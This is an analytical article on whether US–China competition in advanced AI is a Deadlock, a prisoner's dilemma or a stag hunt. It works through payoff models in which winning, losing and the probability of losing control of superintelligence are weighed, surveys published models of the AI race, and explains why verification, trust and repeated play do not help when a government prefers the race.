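# Deadlock as a model of US–China competition in advanced AI

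## What Deadlock is, and how it differs from a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt

Deadlock is a game in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Each of two players chooses between cooperating and competing, and each prefers the outcome in which both compete to the one in which both cooperate. Whether Deadlock describes the competition between the United States and China in advanced AI depends on what the two governments want. One question is whether each would want to stop building more capable AI if the other verifiably stopped. Another is whether each would rather both stopped or both carried on, if it could not have only its rival stop.

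A government has Deadlock preferences if it would rather both countries continued the AI race than both stopped. No agreement to stop can by itself make that government better off, however good the inspections are. In the more familiar description of AI competition, as a prisoner's dilemma, both governments would gain from a joint halt but have trouble achieving one.

### Four outcomes and three orderings

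Each side has two choices. Racing, written D for "defect", means pushing AI capability ahead as fast as possible. Restraint, written C for "cooperate", means accepting a stated limit on doing so. The limit in this section is a verified halt to building more capable systems, except where the text names another. Two choices on each side make four outcomes, written with one's own choice first:

- CC: both restrain.
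- DD: both race.
- DC: I race while my rival restrains.
- CD: I restrain while my rival races.

A dominant strategy is a choice that serves a player better than the alternative, whatever the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a state in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, RAND, 2025).

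Kenneth Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, used games of this kind to ask when states cooperate without any authority above them. Oye points out that only the order of preferences matters in a game played only once, so the numbers in the tables below are ranks, from 3 (best) to 0 (worst). The United States picks the row, China picks the column, and the American payoff comes first in each cell.

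In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, yet both would get lighter sentences if both kept silent than if both informed. Each suspect's preference ordering is DC > CC > DD > CD.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

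In a prisoner's dilemma, if China restrains, the United States gets 3 by racing and 2 by restraining. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does. The same is true for China, so both race and get 1 each, although they would each get 2 if both restrained.

The stag hunt, also known as an assurance game or trust dilemma, comes from a parable by Rousseau. Hunters who surround a stag will all eat well if they all hold their places, but a hunter who doubts the others will run after a passing rabbit. Each player's preference ordering is CC > DC > DD > CD.

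| Stag hunt | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a stag hunt, neither side has a dominant strategy. Each does best by matching the other's choice, so the game has two equilibria, one where both restrain and one where both race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain) has this form. Its illustrative payoffs for each side are 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for joint racing and 0 for restraining alone.

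Deadlock has the ordering DC > DD > CC > CD. Stanford's *Other Dilemmas*, a short teaching page, gives this matrix:

| Deadlock | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Deadlock is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs for a joint race and a joint halt exchanged. Racing is still each side's dominant strategy, so both race, but each now gets its second-best outcome and would be worse off under a joint halt. Stanford's example is two countries that fail to reach an arms control agreement because they do not want to disarm.

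Mutual racing is an equilibrium in all three games, so an observer who sees two countries racing cannot tell from that alone which game they are playing.

### Two questions that sort the games

Two comparisons separate the games, and one can put both to a government as questions about its own wishes.

| | Would I race if sure that the rival restrained? (DC against CC) | Do I prefer both racing to both restraining? (DD against CC) |
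|---|---|---|
| **Stag hunt** | No | No |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | Yes | No |
| **Deadlock** | Yes | Yes |

The differences matter because each game calls for a different response. In a stag hunt, a government needs assurance that the other side will keep its word. In a prisoner's dilemma, assurance doesn't help by itself, because a government that trusts its rival completely will still want to cheat. Both sides will keep to the bargain only if there is a penalty for cheating or the prospect of many future dealings. In Deadlock, there is no bargain to enforce unless someone changes what a government wants or offers it something on another issue.

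Good evidence that Washington would go on racing after a verified Chinese halt would rule out a stag hunt, but it would not establish Deadlock, because a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also go on racing. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, includes a prisoner's dilemma about lethal autonomous weapons. The narrator's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival keeps to its limits, which yields "a decisive edge in the air". The narrator also regards a strict, verifiable limit on both sides as a solid result and mutual acceleration as a dangerous arms race. A government with these preferences would cheat on a treaty if it could, but it would still prefer a treaty that nobody could cheat on to no treaty.

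The reverse inference is valid. Every ordering above assumes that a racing government is better off if its rival restrains itself than if its rival races too (DC > DD). So a government that prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint (DD > CC) must also prefer racing alone to mutual restraint (DC > CC). A yes to the second question, the one that identifies Deadlock, therefore implies a yes to the first.

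Politicians who talk about the race rarely address either question. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes several American politicians, including Senator Cruz ("America has to beat China in the AI race") and Senator Cantwell ("we want to win against China"), both from a Senate hearing in May 2025. Both senators assume that China is racing. In all three games, a government wants to race if its rival is racing, so these remarks don't show what the senators would want if China stopped.

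Both questions also depend on a third comparison, that being left behind is worse than a race between both sides (DD > CD). A government that would rather be left behind than have both sides race is playing Chicken, which Oye orders as DC > CC > CD > DD. Someone might hold that view if they think a two-sided race is very likely to end in disaster and a one-sided race is much less likely to.

### One unwilling side is enough

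The matrix above is symmetric because both governments prefer the race. Oye's definition of Deadlock also includes asymmetric games. He writes that if at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation, coordinating their policies cannot produce a mutual gain. His symmetric example is a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer arms racing to arms control. An asymmetric case arises in trade when one government believes in open markets and the other believes in economic self-sufficiency, and so prefers protection on both sides to openness on both sides.

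In one example of an asymmetric Deadlock, one country has the Deadlock payoffs and the other has those of the prisoner's dilemma. Moving from a race to a joint halt takes the first country from 2 down to 1 and the second from 1 up to 2. (The numbers are ranks within each country's own preferences, so one country's gain cannot be weighed against the other's loss.) The second country can sincerely want a treaty and propose one for years without changing the result.

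Even if the second country has stag hunt preferences and would gladly stop if the first did too, both countries will race. The second can work out that the first will race whatever happens, so its best reply is to race as well. Its behavior then looks the same as that of a country that wanted the race all along.

Game theorists have paid Deadlock little attention because, according to Oye, the conflict follows so directly from the payoffs that there is no puzzle to solve. The prisoner's dilemma is more interesting because in it two rational players fail to get something they both want. But the games that interest theorists may not be the ones that states play most often. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. Scholars had used both games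 to support the view that much conflict comes from the lack of a world authority rather than from the aggressive intentions of governments.

Oye turned Wagner's warning into a rule of thumb, modelled on the advice to medical students that hoofbeats mean a horse before they mean a zebra. An analyst who observes conflict should first suspect Deadlock, and only then ask why two states failed to realise an interest they shared. The case for this order depends on Deadlock being common. For advanced AI, there is at least one reason to expect a shared interest that ordinary arms races lack. If the winner lost control of what it built, both countries could be destroyed, and Katzke and Futerman observe that even a state that cares only about its own survival must count human extinction among its worst outcomes. The rule still has some use here, because much of the formal work on the AI race never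 checks whether the game is Deadlock.

Some models rule out Deadlock by assumption. In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries each choose between baseline development and accelerated development that neglects risk. One of them is certain to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. The first to build it receives A, the other receives B, and if either has accelerated, both may pay a cost c for the added danger. When both choose the same path, each has an even chance of coming first, so each expects (A + B)/2 if both choose baseline development and (A + B)/2 − c if both accelerate. Since c is positive, both countries always do worse when both accelerate than when neither does.

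Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a richer model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, with a leader and a laggard, but it has the same feature. If both sides pause, each keeps the same chance of winning, and the model's 15 per cent risk of catastrophe from racing disappears. In both models, then, someone still wins when both countries hold back, and neither country loses its chance of being the winner. Models built this way can help to distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt, but they cannot show that an AI race is not a Deadlock.

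Other payoffs also produce the Deadlock ordering. In each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player who develops unsafely against a safe opponent earns 2.4. Two unsafe players earn 2 each, two safe players earn 1 each, and a safe player facing an unsafe one earns 0.6. The paper calls this game Deadlock. Mutual safety becomes better than mutual unsafe development only when the experimenters add a risk above about 13 per cent at the end of the race.

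### Why a government might prefer the race

The most important prize in these arguments is a decisive advantage, a lead in AI large enough for its holder to impose its will on every rival. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who expects those with superintelligence to "wield complete dominance over those who don't". They add that a decisive advantage requires a very fast jump in military capability, since rivals could keep pace with a gradual one, and that the jump must undermine existing deterrents, above all the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

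Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the main motive advocates of racing give is fear that an opponent will reach AGI first. A government moved only by that fear has good reason to favor a joint halt, which removes the threat. Katzke and Futerman assume that states race for security and not for expansion or hegemony, and the stag hunt follows fairly naturally from that assumption.

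It follows much less naturally for a government that wants the decisive advantage for itself. Racing against a rival that has stopped would make victory nearly certain. Racing against one that is also racing would leave a chance of victory, perhaps a good one if the government thinks it is ahead. A joint halt would leave no chance while it lasted, and stopping alone would give the rival the advantage. A government that ranks the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, has Deadlock preferences. The risks of losing the race and of losing control of the winning system both make a joint halt more attractive, and how they weigh against the hope of winning can differ between the two countries. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay, notes that the side favoured to win can be in Deadlock while the other is not, provided the probability of catastrophe is low enough.

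In practice the two motives are hard to separate. A government that believes only its own superiority can keep it safe has defensive reasons but still has Deadlock preferences. A government can also have these preferences without wanting dominance. Like the believer in self-sufficiency in Oye's trade example, it may value what a treaty would take away, such as growth or medical progress from better AI, more than it fears the rival having it too.

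A government can be in Deadlock over one kind of restraint and not another, because treaties differ in how much they require it to give up. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman judged that the dominant view in American politics was that the United States should keep a general technological lead over China. They stressed that this does not require a race to superintelligence. A government with that aim would probably refuse a halt to AI progress in general but might accept a ban on superintelligence alone.

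The studies above also differ in what they count as restraint. It means ordinary, more careful development for Abraham and colleagues, a complete pause on superintelligence for Roussel and colleagues, and a cap on autonomous weapons in the scenario from *GT-HarmBench*. If a government refuses one of these limits, that is only weak evidence about whether it would accept the others.

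## When an AI race is a Deadlock: the payoff models

Whether a government would prefer a race to a joint halt depends on how much it values winning, how much it fears losing, and how likely it thinks a disaster is. An online essay from 2026 turns these into a simple model, in which two countries may race to build superintelligence and the first to build it wins. The model needs four quantities:

- W is what it is worth to a country to build superintelligence first and keep control of it.
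- L is what it is worth to have the rival do so. It is normally negative.
- D is the value of loss of control, which is very negative and the same for both. (Standing alone, D always means this payoff. In DC, DD and CD it still means racing.)
- p is the probability that the winner loses control of what it has built.

A joint halt has a payoff of 0, so the other payoffs measure how much better or worse each outcome is than a world where nobody builds superintelligence. A country that races alone is certain to build it first, and if both countries race, each has an even chance of doing so.

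### Deriving the thresholds

A country that races alone keeps control with probability 1 − p, and gets W. With probability p it loses control, and gets D. A country that restrains itself while its rival races gets L or D with the same probabilities. If both race, each has half a chance of W and half a chance of L, provided that the winner keeps control. So the four outcomes are worth:

- DC = (1 − p)W + pD
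- DD = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD
- CD = (1 − p)L + pD
- CC = 0

DC exceeds DD by (1 − p)(W − L)/2, and DD exceeds CD by the same amount, so as long as winning is better than losing, a country always ranks DC above DD and DD above CD. Only the rank of the joint halt, whose payoff is 0, can vary. The country is in Deadlock if the joint halt ranks between DD and CD, in a prisoner's dilemma if it ranks between DC and DD, and in a stag hunt if it ranks above all three.

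A higher p lowers the payoff of every outcome except the halt, so as p rises the game changes from Deadlock to a prisoner's dilemma and then to a stag hunt. Deadlock ends when DD = 0, at p = M/(M − D), where M = (W + L)/2 is the average of winning and losing. The stag hunt begins when DC = 0, at p = W/(W − D).

Suppose that W = 100, L = −50 and D = −900, which makes M 25. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how either government values the outcomes. Deadlock then ends at p = 25/925, or about 2.7 per cent, and the stag hunt begins at p = 100/1,000, or 10 per cent. The table shows the rounded payoffs at one value of p in each range.

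| p | DC | DD | CC | CD | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 16 | 0 | −59 | Deadlock |
| 5% | 50 | −21 | 0 | −93 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 15% | −50 | −114 | 0 | −178 | Stag hunt |

The thresholds are very sensitive to D. If loss of control were only as bad as winning is good (D = −100), Deadlock would last until p reached 20 per cent and the prisoner's dilemma until 50 per cent. If it were 99 times as bad (D = −9,900), Deadlock would end at about 0.25 per cent and the stag hunt would begin at 1 per cent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) gives a reason to choose a large negative D, warning that by racing the United States could lose to China or provoke a war that might turn nuclear, and that losing control of superintelligence could be far worse than either.

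L does not appear in the formula for the stag hunt threshold. A government that is sure its rival has stopped has no race to lose, so fear of losing can't tempt it to keep racing. L does affect the Deadlock threshold. Contrary to what most talk about the race would suggest, a worse loss lowers M and narrows the range of p in which a government prefers the race. So a belief like Aschenbrenner's, quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" strengthens the case for a joint halt.

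### Favourites, underdogs and even stakes

One side may well be ahead, which would make the odds uneven. Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning if both race. M becomes 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−50) = 70 for the United States and 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−50) = −20 for China. The United States is in Deadlock whenever p is below 70/970, or about 7.2 per cent. China is never in Deadlock, because its expected payoff from racing is negative even with no risk of disaster.

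| p | United States (80% chance) | China (20% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 7.2% | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 7.2% to 10% | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 10% | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |

The stag hunt still begins at 10 per cent for both countries, because a country that races alone wins regardless of what its chances would be if both raced.

With these values of W and L, a country needs a better than one-in-three chance of winning to be in Deadlock. If the American chance fell from 80 to 60 per cent, giving China a 40 per cent chance, the United States would be in Deadlock only below about 4.3 per cent, and China below about 1.1 per cent. A narrower gap would make the leader more willing to stop and the follower less willing.

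Whether a government is in Deadlock depends on what it believes about its chances, and the two governments' estimates need not add up to 100 per cent. If each put its chances at 80 per cent, both would be in Deadlock below 7.2 per cent, although at least one of them would be wrong.

Now suppose that the odds are even again and that losing is as bad as winning is good, so L = −W. M is then 0 and DD = pD, which is negative for any p above 0, so the game is no longer a Deadlock. Each country stands to lose as much as it might gain, so the race has no expected gain to offset even a tiny risk of disaster. Each may still want to race while the other stops, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 10 per cent and a stag hunt when it is above.

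People who describe the race as a fight between two systems, only one of which can survive, often seem to mean something close to L = −W. That view implies that a joint halt is better than a race for two evenly matched countries, but not necessarily for a favourite. With L = −100 and an 80 per cent chance of winning, the United States has M = 60 and is in Deadlock below 6.25 per cent. But if the two countries agree about the odds, their values of M add up to 0, so they can't both be positive. Both countries can be in Deadlock only if at least one of them is overconfident or the race is about more than who dominates whom.

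### Why other models do not find Deadlock

In the best-known models, the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. These results follow from different assumptions, and it helps to translate those assumptions into the terms above.

Katzke and Futerman assume that states race only for security, an assumption known as defensive realism. In their example, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. If a Chinese victory is as bad as loss of control, building is the smaller risk, so the United States builds. A reliable agreement with China would remove most of the 20 per cent risk, and with it the reason to build.

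In the model above, defensive realism amounts to assuming that victory has no value beyond safety, which a joint halt would also provide. W is then 0, so DC is pD, which is worse than a halt for any positive p, and the game is a stag hunt. A government that gives victory its full value of 100 but agrees that losing is as bad as loss of control (L = −900) can still be in Deadlock, but only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 90 per cent.

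Abraham and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, do give the winner a prize. In their model, a country that develops carefully against an accelerating rival has a chance x, below 0.5, of coming first. If the rival is careful, accelerating raises a country's chance from 0.5 to 1 − x. The gain from accelerating is therefore (0.5 − x)(A − B), where A and B are the values of coming first and second. If this gain is more than c, the shared harm from the added danger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, the game is a stag hunt, a kind of coordination game. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, for example, the dividing line is c = 24. In an appendix, they consider a world in which both countries do best when both accelerate. This requires c to be negative, so that less careful development does good on balance, which they call implausible.

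Their appendix covers a single-step race. They also have a version with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries receive interim returns until it does. In that version, Deadlock is possible with a positive c. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance in any round that AGI does not arrive. By their formula, both countries prefer joint acceleration if its interim return to each of them exceeds that of joint caution by at least a ninth of c per round. Abraham and colleagues show that cooperation can last if caution brings higher interim returns. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the large sums that companies earn from new AI models are some reason to doubt it.

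Interim returns also explain the Deadlock in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Two unsafe players have the same chance of the final prize as two safe ones, but earn more in every round. Before accounting for risk, the expected totals for a safe pair and an unsafe pair are in the ratio 59 to 68, which gives the experiment's 13 per cent threshold.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation between the United States and China yields the most economic growth, but each does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, all of which make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he adds existential and systemic risks that build up over time. Cooperation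 in this model is different from a halt, so a government that thinks a halt would reduce its growth could accept everything in Root's opening model and still be in Deadlock over a treaty to stop.

Roussel and colleagues find four possible "worlds", depending on how far ahead the leader is and how costly loss of control would be:

- In Safe Harmony, loss of control is so costly that both countries pause whatever the other does.
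- In Trust, each pauses if it expects the other to pause.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake it.
- In Preemption, the only stable outcome is that both race.

The formulas in the appendix rule out Deadlock in the Preemption world, because neither country ever prefers a joint race to a joint pause. Let v be a country's expected payoff from a joint pause, which is never negative in this model, and let C be the harm from loss of control, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. A joint race is worth 0.85v − 0.15C, which is less than v for both leader and laggard, however small C is. According to a footnote, Preemption includes the prisoner's dilemma but is not identical to it. The remaining cases are mixed, with one country that would race whatever happened and another that would gladly have paused but races because its rival does.

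Each threshold in the appendix compares racing with pausing for one country while the other's choice stays fixed; none compares a joint race with a joint pause. For two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, the formulas give Preemption when C is below about 1.6, Trust when it is between about 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony above that. A mutual pause therefore becomes stable once loss of control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. In the simpler model, with the same 15 per cent risk, it would have to be about 5.7 times as bad. Roussel and colleagues' threshold is lower because they assume smaller gains from racing alone and smaller losses from pausing. In their model, a country that races against an equal rival who has paused wins about 82 per cent of the time instead of always, and if both pause, each still has an even chance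 of eventually winning.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision of a country already in a race. The country suffers the catastrophe whether it or its rival causes it, so the harm counts equally against racing and holding back, and cancels out. The simple model has the same property, because the difference between the DD and CD payoffs, (1 − p)(W − L)/2, does not depend on the size of the catastrophe, D.

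Enough danger can still make a treaty attractive. Tan's result, in which D cancels, applies to a government choosing whether to press on when its rival is certain to. A treaty offers a choice between both countries racing and neither racing, and D does not cancel there because a joint halt avoids the catastrophe altogether. Tan also finds that countries in such a race deploy AGI even when its expected value, with the risk included, is negative. If a halt is worth 0, those countries would prefer it to the race, so they are not in Deadlock.

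### Can a lead become a decisive advantage?

Everything so far assumes that the first country to build superintelligence gets an enormous prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute this in *Against racing to AGI*. There may be no single level of capability at which AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone with weaker AI, though advocates of racing tend to imagine one. Perhaps a country at level 30 could dominate a rival at level 15 but could do little to one at level 29. Winning would then require a long lead, which may be hard to get.

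They give several reasons. If adding computing power and data improves AI less and less, catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it, and a follower can also train its models on the outputs of the leader's. AI companies are usually rated at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, and only level 5 would keep out a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state, so a rival might steal the leading model. A rival that could neither catch up nor steal the model might turn to sabotage or missile strikes on data centres. Military strength may also depend more on large numbers of drones and other weapons than on clever software, in which case a lead in AI would take time to produce a military lead.

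The usual reply is that AI might begin to improve AI, quickly turning a lead of a few months into an enormous one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen, and that better algorithms could get around the limits on computing power and data. But they argue that such fast progress would also make loss of control more likely, and a country that has lost control of its AI has no advantage over anyone. They don't regard any of these arguments as conclusive, and security could improve too. Still, a government would need to be very confident about several open technical questions to treat a decisive advantage as assured.

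They show the effect of their doubts in a series of payoff matrices. The first, which they attribute to advocates of racing, gives 4 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 2 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone. The dangers of racing lower the payoff for a joint race to 1, and doubts about decisive advantage lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, the same as for joint restraint. Racing is then no longer a dominant strategy. But even the first matrix ranks joint restraint above a joint race, so their argument addresses only advocates who see a prisoner's dilemma. An advocate with Deadlock preferences would reject that matrix because they prefer a joint race to joint restraint.

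In the simple model, doubts about decisive advantage move both W and L closer to zero. If a lead has a one-in-five chance of becoming decisive and is otherwise worth nothing to either side, W falls to 20 and L rises to −10. If D stays at −900, Deadlock then ends at about 0.55 per cent and the stag hunt begins at about 2.2 per cent, so these doubts make a treaty much more attractive.

That calculation keeps p fixed, however, and the two probably move together. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to overpower a superpower's military would, if it escaped control, threaten the country that built it. It is natural to turn this around and say that someone who doubts that AI could defeat a superpower should also doubt that it could defeat everyone. If p falls to a fifth of its former value along with the prize, the government is back roughly where it started. (The link isn't perfect, because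 some of the dangers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list, such as people gradually handing power to machines, don't require any AI to win a war.)

### What a joint halt is worth

Any outcome can serve as the zero point, so a joint halt can be valued at 0, but W and L must then include everything a halt would prevent. Superintelligence might do much more than determine which country dominates the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list faster economic growth, cures for diseases and slower ageing among the reasons people give for developing AI quickly. Much of this would benefit both countries, whichever one built the technology.

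Suppose these shared benefits are worth 30 to each country as long as the winner keeps control. W rises to 130, L to −20 and M to 55. At even odds, Deadlock now ends at about 5.8 per cent instead of 2.7. The shared benefits also restore Deadlock in the case where it had disappeared, when losing the contest for dominance is exactly as bad as winning it is good. The gain and loss from the contest cancel out and the 30 remains, so both countries are in Deadlock below about 3.2 per cent.

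Doubts about decisive advantage reduce the stakes to 20 and −10. Adding the shared benefits of 30 to each makes W 50 and L 20. A government then prefers a joint race to a joint halt whenever p is below about 3.7 per cent. Below about 2.2 per cent, it would even rather be left behind than have both sides stop. Governments that see AI as a very useful technology with a small chance of disaster can therefore be in Deadlock even if neither wants to dominate the other.

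The value of restraint also depends on what a treaty would forbid. A ban on superintelligence alone might allow the narrower systems that speed up medical research. If it preserved the full benefit of 30, Deadlock would end at about 2.6 per cent, almost exactly where it did before the benefits were included. People disagree about how much of the benefit would survive such a ban, since the most impressive promises are usually about the most capable systems.

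Suppose instead that both countries pause until the technology is safe, then resume with the same odds as before, and that the delay reduces their gains by a tenth. With the shared benefits included, the pause is worth 49.5 to each country, against 55 for a race without risk, and Deadlock ends at a p of under 0.6 per cent. If the delay did not reduce their gains, there would be no Deadlock at any positive p. Abraham and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues in effect assume a pause without this loss when they let someone win after both sides have held back.

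A country that is ahead may not believe that its odds would stay the same after a pause. Suppose, using the original numbers without shared benefits, that the United States has an 80 per cent chance of winning now but expects only an even chance after a pause, because China would use the time to catch up. Racing is then worth 70 before risk, and pausing is worth 25. Even if the pause removed all danger, the United States would prefer to race whenever p was below about 4.6 per cent. The leader's attitude to a pause may therefore depend less on the delay itself than on whether it expects to keep its lead.

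A halt could also be bad in itself. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could enhance strategic stability. A government that agreed with her might value a joint halt at, say, −20, and would then be in Deadlock up to about 4.9 per cent.

### Whether leaders act on the risk

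With the original numbers, the game changes from Deadlock to a stag hunt as p rises from 2.7 to 10 per cent. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely. Roussel and colleagues report that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are often around 5 per cent, but that between 38 and 51 per cent of some 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes that bad. Roussel and colleagues settle on 15 per cent for a broader definition of catastrophe that includes permanent loss of control. At 15 per cent, the original numbers give a stag hunt. At 5 per cent, they give a prisoner's dilemma if the odds are even, and Deadlock for the United States if it has an 80 per cent chance of winning. Two officials with the same view of the stakes could therefore reach different conclusions about which game they are in because they had read different surveys.

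A leader might also ignore p, which in the model means setting it to 0. A joint race is then better than a joint halt whenever M is positive. Roussel and colleagues stress that states act on the risk as they perceive it, and argue that this perception is rising. Their evidence includes open letters from scientists, opinion polls, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes that followed. This shows that governments are discussing the risk. It is much weaker evidence that any government would give up an advantage because of the risk, since governments give up very little by signing a declaration or opening an institute.

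Leaders may also value the outcomes differently from the countries they lead. Roussel and colleagues mention the four-year American election cycle, which can favour policies with quick benefits over those that are better for the country in the long run. Katzke and Futerman observe that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as foreign rivals, which would make a coup far easier. They count this as a danger of winning. It lowers W for the country, but it might raise W for the few people in control, who could then be in Deadlock while the public was not.

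The model uses the same p whether one country races or two do, but competition between them may itself make development more dangerous, which also matters to a leader who takes the risk seriously. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. Advocates of speed reply that safety research needs advanced systems to study, so slowing development also delays safety research.

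If the critics are right, p is higher when both countries race than when one builds alone. This lowers the payoff from a joint race but not from racing alone, which widens the range in which a government is in a prisoner's dilemma. If the difference in risk is large enough, the game becomes Chicken, where a country would rather be left behind than have both race. With W = 100, L = −50 and D = −900, being left behind is worth −67 if a lone builder carries a 2 per cent risk. A joint race is worse than that once its own risk reaches about 10 per cent.

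## Why negotiation fails in a Deadlock, and what can still be traded

A government in Deadlock would turn down an arms deal even if nobody could break it. When arms talks stall, diplomats usually call for better inspections, trust-building gestures, or a longer relationship in which a cheater would have more to lose, but none of these would change that government's decision.

In the simple model, with even odds and a 1 per cent risk of losing control, a country gets about 90 from racing alone, 16 from a joint race, 0 from a joint halt and −59 from halting alone.

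### Verification, trust and repetition

Perfect inspections would make it impossible for either country to race in secret. That removes the payoffs of 90 and −59, leaving each government to choose between 16 if both race and 0 if neither does. Each still races because it prefers 16 to 0, not because it fears being cheated.

Trust does not help either, because with these payoffs it makes racing slightly more attractive. A government that is sure its rival will stop gains 90 by racing (90 rather than 0), while one that is sure its rival will race gains 75 (16 rather than −59).

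Oye lists steps that a government can take alone to make a bargain safer. It can buy defensive weapons instead of offensive ones, station troops on an ally's frontier as a kind of hostage, or publicise an agreement so that breaking it has worse consequences. These steps reduce what a government could gain by exploiting its rival, or what the rival fears from being exploited, but they don't change how much either government values a joint race or a joint halt.

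Repetition is the standard solution to a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who cheats today loses the other's cooperation tomorrow. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, gives the example of two states that leave each other's spy satellites alone because each knows the other could retaliate in kind. This works because each would rather both keep their satellites than both lose them. A state that would give up its own satellites to be rid of its rival's has no reason to fear retaliation. Likewise, the penalty for breaking an AI treaty would be a return to the race, which a government in Deadlock prefers to the treaty.

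The folk theorem in game theory generalizes this. If two players meet repeatedly, with no known last meeting, and care enough about the future, they can sustain any pattern of play that gives each a higher average payoff than it could guarantee itself whatever the other did. In Deadlock, a player who always races gets DD if the other races and DC if it doesn't, so it can guarantee itself at least DD. Permanent joint restraint gives each player only CC, which is less than DD, so even very patient players can't sustain it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the guaranteed payoff is also DD, but CC is higher.

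### Taking turns

Under the folk theorem, the players have one way to do better than constant racing, which is to take turns. Suppose DC = 5, DD = 2, CC = 1 and CD = 0. If the two sides alternate, one racing while the other restrains itself, each gets 5 in one round and 0 in the next, for an average of 2.5. If both always raced, each would get 2.

The side that restrains itself first has to wait for its reward, so it must care about the future. If a breach means that both sides race forever, the bargain holds only if a payoff in the next round is worth at least two-thirds as much to that side as the same payoff now. A second condition is that DC and CD add up to more than twice DD, because otherwise turn-taking is no better than a constant race. If DC were 3, turn-taking would average 1.5 per round, and both sides would rather race.

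In the AI model with even odds, turn-taking gains nothing. The average of DC and CD is (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD, which is also the formula for DD, because an even race is a coin toss and alternating wins is worth the same as tossing a coin for them. With uneven odds, a favourite with an 80 per cent chance of winning would want more than 80 per cent of the turns, and its rival would want more than 20 per cent.

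Countries cannot take turns winning a winner-take-all race, because a country that builds superintelligence on its first turn has already won. Oye says that a game counts as repeated only if one round leaves the payoffs of later rounds much the same. Decisions about military budgets meet that condition fairly well. A decisive advantage in AI would be more like a surprise attack, which fails the condition because it changes what both sides can do afterwards.

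Competition over ordinary AI products, with new models every few months, is more like the budgets. Even there, taking turns may leave both sides worse off. In the round-by-round game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, each player would average 1.5 by alternating, compared with 2 if both were always unsafe.

### Unilateral cuts, tacit bargaining and formal talks

*Arms Races and Cooperation* (Downs, Rocke and Siverson, 1985) compares three ways of slowing an arms race. A state can cut its own arms first, bargain tacitly by matching the rival's moves without a formal agreement, or negotiate. How well each should work depends on what the rival wants, and the payoffs give a rough guide.

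| | Rival has stag hunt preferences | Rival has prisoner's dilemma preferences | Rival has Deadlock preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unilateral action** | Rival follows if it believes the cut is real | Rival takes advantage, unless it expects to lose by it later | Rival takes advantage |
| **Tacit bargaining** | Works if each can see what the other does | Works if the game repeats and each can see cheating in time | Rival has no wish to match a cut |
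| **Negotiation** | Helps each side to reassure the other | Helps to set up inspections and penalties | Fails, unless the deal includes another issue |

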